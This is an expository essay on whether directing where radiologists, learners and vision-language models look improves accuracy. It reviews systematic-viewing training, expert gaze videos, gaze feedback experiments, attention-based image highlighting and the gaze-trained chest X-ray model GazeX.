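To test whether looking in a certain way improves answers, researchers have to change where people or models look and check whether they get more answers right. Differences between how experts and novices look at images can't show this, and neither can the signs of error that trained detectors find in a model's attention. The test works only if the change affects where people or models look and doesn't help them in some other way. For example, a teacher who points at a nodule moves the student's eyes to it, but also tells the student where it is.

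### Teaching students how to search

Radiology textbooks recommend systematic viewing, in which the reader checks the structures in an image in a fixed order. The idea is that a fixed order helps readers cover the whole image, and that covering the whole image keeps them from missing lesions. For *Systematic viewing in radiology*, Ellen Kok and her colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 75 second-year medical students to three kinds of training. All the students watched a video of about 30 minutes on chest X-rays and eight diseases, but the advice on how to search differed:

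- *Systematic viewing.* Check six groups of structures in order, from the windpipe to the soft tissues and bones.
- *Full coverage.* Divide the image into a 3-by-3 grid and inspect every square, in any order.
- *Non-systematic viewing.* Start with whatever attracts your attention, and don't follow an order.

The students practised on five images, then searched 22 X-rays with 54 abnormalities in total and clicked on everything that looked abnormal.

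| Training | Image covered | Abnormalities found | X-rays without a false alarm | Time to reach an abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-systematic | 60% | 47% | 50% | 6.7 s |
| Full coverage | 67% | 39% | 57% | 10.6 s |
| Systematic | 65% | 45% | 61% | 12.0 s |

Full-coverage training made students look at more of the image, but they found about four fewer of the 54 abnormalities than the non-systematic group, a statistically significant difference. Kok's team suspects that dividing the chest by a grid rather than by its anatomy distracted the students. Looking at more of the image wasn't enough to improve detection, which makes sense if readers miss many lesions while looking at them. Second-year students have also had little practice at recognizing lesions.

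The systematic group did about as well as the non-systematic group, and the differences in false alarms weren't significant. But this is a weaker test, because the training hardly changed the order in which students looked. The researchers laid a 7-by-7 grid over each X-ray, listed the squares in the order a student first looked at them, and compared the lists for different X-rays:

distance = changes needed to turn one list into the other ÷ squares in the longer list

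If a student visits squares A, B, C and D on one X-ray and A, C, B and D on the next, it takes two changes to turn one order into the other, so the distance is 2/4 = 0.5. A student who always used the same order would score 0. The systematic group averaged 0.87, and the other two groups averaged 0.89. The difference was statistically significant, but the systematic group's students were still far from following a fixed order, and they tended to abandon the order when an abnormality was obvious. One training session may have been too short.

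*The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021) describes another trial in which systematic viewing increased coverage but didn't significantly improve the detection of lesions. Experienced radiologists may even do worse with an imposed order. Kok's team cites experiments in which a checklist harmed radiologists' performance, possibly because it interfered with their habits.

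Copying an expert's search may be the wrong goal for novices. Experts find a lesion quickly because they know what lesions look like and where to expect them, so telling a novice to look at the abnormality sooner makes no sense, as van der Gijp and colleagues point out. Kok's team suggests teaching students to check a diagnosis systematically after making it. In research on electrocardiograms, instructions to go back over the traces after a first diagnosis improved performance.

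### Showing learners an expert's eye movements

Teachers can also show learners where an expert looks, using a video of the expert doing a task with a moving marker for their gaze and often a spoken explanation. These videos are called eye movement modelling examples. *Using eye movement modelling examples to guide visual attention* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 25 studies and found that the videos guided learners' attention and improved their performance. A broader review, *Visualizing a Task Performer’s Gaze to Foster Observers’ Performance and Learning*, covers 78 experiments in fields such as sport, medicine and aviation.

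Guiding people's attention sometimes helps them learn, but not always. *ECEM 2017* (2017), a collection of conference abstracts, includes an experiment in which 108 pupils, aged 12 on average, watched someone solve geometry problems. Those who could also see where the person was looking did better on a later test than those who couldn't. But the experiment's abstract also mentions earlier studies with older learners, in which the gaze display guided attention without improving problem-solving.

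The researchers had expected the gaze display to help most when the spoken explanation was ambiguous, because it shows which line or angle the speaker means. It helped just as much when the explanation was clear. This counts against the idea that the display helped by clarifying what the speaker meant, but it doesn't establish that the pupils learned more because they looked in the right places.

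In *The Differential Impact of Gaze Cues and Their Social Information* (2026), gaze markers directed people's attention largely regardless of whose gaze they thought they were following. But people who believed the gaze came from an expert were more motivated and learned more. Part of the benefit of showing learners an expert's gaze can therefore come from their belief that it is an expert's.

In *An eye movement pre-training fosters the comprehension of processes and functions*, people followed a moving black circle with their eyes before studying how a technical system works. As the title indicates, the training improved comprehension. But while studying the material, the trained group spent no more time looking at the relevant parts than the untrained group did.

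People who looked at those parts for longer did learn more, with a correlation of 0.38. But the training seems to have worked in some way other than making people look longer, which someone who saw only that correlation might not expect. The experiment had only about 38 participants, so it could have missed a modest change in looking time.

These videos also aren't a pure test of expert gaze, because they are designed to teach. *Eye tracking in Educational Science* argues that there is no point in trying to make novices act like experts. Its method uses experts who are also experienced teachers. They get to know the task before recording, then review the recording to check that a student could follow it. A learner's improvement after watching could therefore come from the quality of the lesson as well as from seeing where the expert looked.

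### Feedback on a reader's own gaze

People remember little about where they have looked, so showing them a record of their own gaze might help them catch mistakes. The benefit seems to depend on what the record marks.

In 1990 Kundel, Nodine and Elizabeth Krupinski showed radiologists the places on chest X-rays where they had looked for a long time without reporting anything. Van De Luecht and Reed report that performance improved by 16% when radiologists took a second look with this kind of feedback. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of looking twice, and the review lists only three radiologists for the 1990 experiment.

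Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, instead showed people which parts of an image they had or hadn't looked at. In six experiments, 109 people searched for a faint coloured shape, usually in an outdoor photograph. In the first three, they could hold down a key to see a red overlay on the areas they had visited, or on those they hadn't. The overlay made them neither more accurate nor faster. In the fourth, a grey layer covered the whole picture and faded wherever they looked. They took longer but were no more accurate.

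In the fifth experiment, showing people where they had looked least appeared to improve their answers, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent targets. They concluded that the earlier result was probably a fluke. After people had answered, the screen showed them the 10 areas, out of 24, that they had looked at least, and they could change their answer. Their score, the share of targets found minus the share of false alarms, was 0.79 with this feedback and 0.66 without. But the highlighted areas included the target in only about 8% of the pictures that had one, and people found just 46% of those targets, so the feedback can't have helped by sending people to a target they had overlooked.

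Peltier and Becker (2017) had a similar result in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. They expected feedback to help people find rare targets, and only one picture in ten contained a target. People searched *Where's Waldo?* scenes (the American name for *Where's Wally?*) or looked for a letter T among Ls. The scores are again targets found minus false alarms, in percentage points.

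| Target | What the display did | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waldo | Uncovered each area when the person looked at it | 50.1 | 63.9 |
| Waldo | Greyed out each area after the person left it | 56.7 | 43.4 |
| Waldo | Uncovered areas automatically in reading order | 49.1 | 32.1 |
| T among Ls | Uncovered each area when the person looked at it | 32.4 | 30.5 |
| T among Ls | Greyed out each area after the person left it | 32.4 | 29.0 |

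Greying out the visited areas of the Waldo scenes made people hurry. They gave up on a scene without Waldo after 19 seconds instead of 30, and returned much less often to areas they had already visited. Each area contained many figures, so the display could grey out an area that someone had only partly searched. A person who glanced at one figure and moved on could miss Waldo standing next to it.

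The 1990 marks show where the reader looked for a long time, so they could prompt the reader to reconsider many of the decision errors, which were about 45% of the misses in Kundel's 1978 study. The later displays show areas the reader hasn't looked at, so they can prevent only search errors, which were about 30%.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. Peltier and Becker cite their earlier finding that most misses of rare targets in laboratory searches happen because people never inspect the target, so there were many errors their feedback could have prevented. The participants also differed, since the 1990 readers were radiologists and Peltier and Becker tested psychology students. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of feedback with the same people and images.

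The 1990 result also isn't evidence that looking in a particular way makes people more accurate. The radiologists had already searched the image in their own way. Their long looks showed which places had caught their attention, and the marks gave them a reason to judge those places again.

### Highlighting what a model attended to

Liu and colleagues, who found that vision-language models often attend to the right evidence before a wrong answer, used that attention to give the models a second chance. Their method, Visual Evidence Augmentation, changes the image rather than the model:

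1. The researchers use about 100 images with evidence boxes drawn by people to find the tenth of a model's layers whose attention best matches the boxes. They do this once per model.
2. For each new question, they average the attention of those layers to get a score for every image patch.
3. They replace the score of any patch that scores more than ten times as high as all its neighbours with the neighbours' average, since such isolated peaks are usually noise. Then they blur the map.
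4. They darken the parts of the image with low scores and have the model answer from the new image.

For a pixel with a score *e* between 0 and 1, the darkening works as follows:

new brightness = (α + (1 − α)e) × old brightness

The researchers set α to 0.5. A pixel with a brightness of 200 stays at 200 if its score is 1, drops to 140 if its score is 0.4, and to 100 if its score is 0. The background stays visible to the model, but the attended parts stand out.

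Eight models answered questions about infographics, scanned documents, receipts and text in photographs. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Model | Source of the attention | Original image | Highlighted image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Qwen2.5-VL | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Itself | 56.6 | 61.2 |
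| Gemma 3 27B | Itself | 69.3 | 75.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Qwen2.5-VL | 38.5 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | Qwen2.5-VL | 49.4 | 54.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen2.5-VL | 79.3 | 83.2 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | Qwen2.5-VL | 79.3 | 82.9 |

Changing the picture improved every model's score, by 5.7 percentage points on average. Telling the models to attend to the visual evidence changed their scores by less than one point in either direction.

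For the four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models, the researchers highlighted images according to Qwen2.5-VL's attention, because extracting these models' own attention caused memory problems. The four models gained 5.8 points on average, compared with 5.5 for the Qwen and Gemma models. The largest gain, 11.1 points, was for the smaller LLaVA-NeXT model, a weak model shown where a stronger one had attended. This is more like showing a student where an expert looked than reminding readers where they looked themselves.

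In both Liu's method and the 1990 feedback, the model or radiologist had often attended to the evidence without using it properly, and drawing attention to it again improved the answers. But the 1990 marks appeared only where the radiologist had reported nothing, while Liu's method highlights the image for every question, whether or not the model's first answer was right. A radiologist can also look at a mark and reject it, while the model has to work with an altered picture.

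The gains therefore don't show that the models had noticed the evidence and dismissed it, as a radiologist might dismiss a nodule. Darkening the background also removes distractions, which alone may help, as it did in the counting experiments with altered pictures. Liu and colleagues compared their method with four others, but none of these darkened random parts of the image, a comparison that would have helped separate these effects.

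One of them had the model extract detailed information from the image and then use it to answer, without highlighting anything. This raised scores by 2.4 to 7.0 points, so working through an image in two steps can help by itself.

The method also relies on some human knowledge about location, because boxes drawn by people determine which layers count. Leaving out this selection lowered the score by 2.4 points. All the questions were about details in one part of an image. Darkening everything else might not help with a question such as whether it is raining, because the evidence can be anywhere in the image.

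The highlighted images helped the larger Gemma model, but about a quarter of its answers still didn't match the reference, so the gains don't show that attention indicates a correct answer.

### Training models on radiologists' gaze

Researchers can also build human gaze into a model during training. Lee and colleagues did this with GazeX, a chest X-ray model with 2 billion parameters based on Qwen2-VL. They used the REFLACX recordings, in which five radiologists dictated their findings while an eye tracker followed their gaze. For each finding, the researchers took the fixations from the 2.5 seconds before the radiologist mentioned it, grouped them into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. They then trained the model on three tasks:

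- predict the gaze clusters and their boxes from the text of a finding
- learn the radiologists' inspection patterns from short videos that show the clusters in order, paired with findings and reports
- put the frames of a shuffled video back in the right order

GazeX learned to predict where radiologists would look. The researchers compared it with a version of Qwen2-VL they had trained to predict boxes from the same kind of gaze data. The gaze-cluster positions GazeX predicted correlated with the real positions at about 0.63, compared with 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically for Qwen2-VL.

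The average similarity between GazeX's attention maps and the radiologists' was 0.87, and the similarity between radiologists was above 0.90. All the radiologists spent most of their time looking at the middle of the chest, so these high figures are hard to interpret without a simple baseline, such as the lung outline described earlier.

GazeX answered 65.1% of questions about chest X-rays correctly, more than any other model in the comparison, including some much larger ones. But those models differ from GazeX in design and training data, and some weren't trained specifically on those questions, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of gaze.

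The better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers left out one of GazeX's three training tasks. Accuracy fell each time, and it fell most without the gaze videos or the reordering task. The gaze training as a whole therefore seems to have helped, although leaving out a task also took away practice with X-rays and findings.

The researchers also compared GazeX with the five radiologists, using the radiologists' majority opinion as the reference. GazeX missed 27% of the findings, about a third more than the average radiologist, who missed 20%, although Lee and colleagues call the results comparable. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because their own reports helped decide what counted as a finding.

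Lee and colleagues justify the design partly by saying that radiologists follow structured routines that reduce the number of missed findings. Research on people gives this only limited support. Radiologists in Kok's first experiment were more systematic than students, but earlier eye-tracking studies cited in *Systematic viewing in radiology* did not find the fixed order that most radiologists say they use. Training students to be systematic also didn't help them find more.

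Neves, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding light on AI in radiology*, reviewed 60 studies that used eye-tracking data with deep learning and found contradictory evidence on whether it helps models detect abnormalities. They attribute the disagreement to differences in how researchers processed the gaze data, which kind of network they used, and what task it performed. Because the studies differ so much, a gain in one is weak evidence that human gaze generally improves models.

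### Human-like attention or the location of the lesion

Gaze data could help a model even if attending like a person doesn't. When a radiologist says "left pleural effusion" just after looking at the bottom of the left lung, the recording connects those words to that place, which an ordinary report doesn't do. The gaze data then works as a rough label for where the effusion is, and a hand-drawn box might serve the same purpose.

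Researchers could separate the two explanations by training the same model on the same X-rays and reports with different location data.

| Training data | Location of the finding | Order of human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations in their original order | Yes | Yes |
| The same fixations in random order | Yes | No |
| Boxes drawn by radiologists | Yes | No |
| Fixations from a different X-ray | No | Yes |

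If the original fixations worked no better than hand-drawn boxes, location alone could explain the gain. If they worked better than the same fixations in random order, the order would have contributed to the gain. If fixations from a different X-ray also helped, the model might have learned a generally useful way of searching, or the extra training task might have helped regardless of its content. The REFLACX radiologists also marked the abnormalities they found, so the data for such a comparison exist.

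GazeX did worse when it was trained without the reordering task, which concerns the sequence of gaze. This hints that the order contributes something beyond location. But the videos in that task show the model where the radiologists looked, so removing the task also removes location information. A fairer comparison would be with a version trained to restore an arbitrary order of the same gaze clusters.

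GazeX might still be useful even if location explains all of its gains. Recording gaze while radiologists dictate could be a cheap way to collect location labels, and when a model shows a region for each finding, a doctor can check that region. Lee and colleagues have not yet measured whether radiologists who use GazeX miss fewer findings or raise fewer false alarms.
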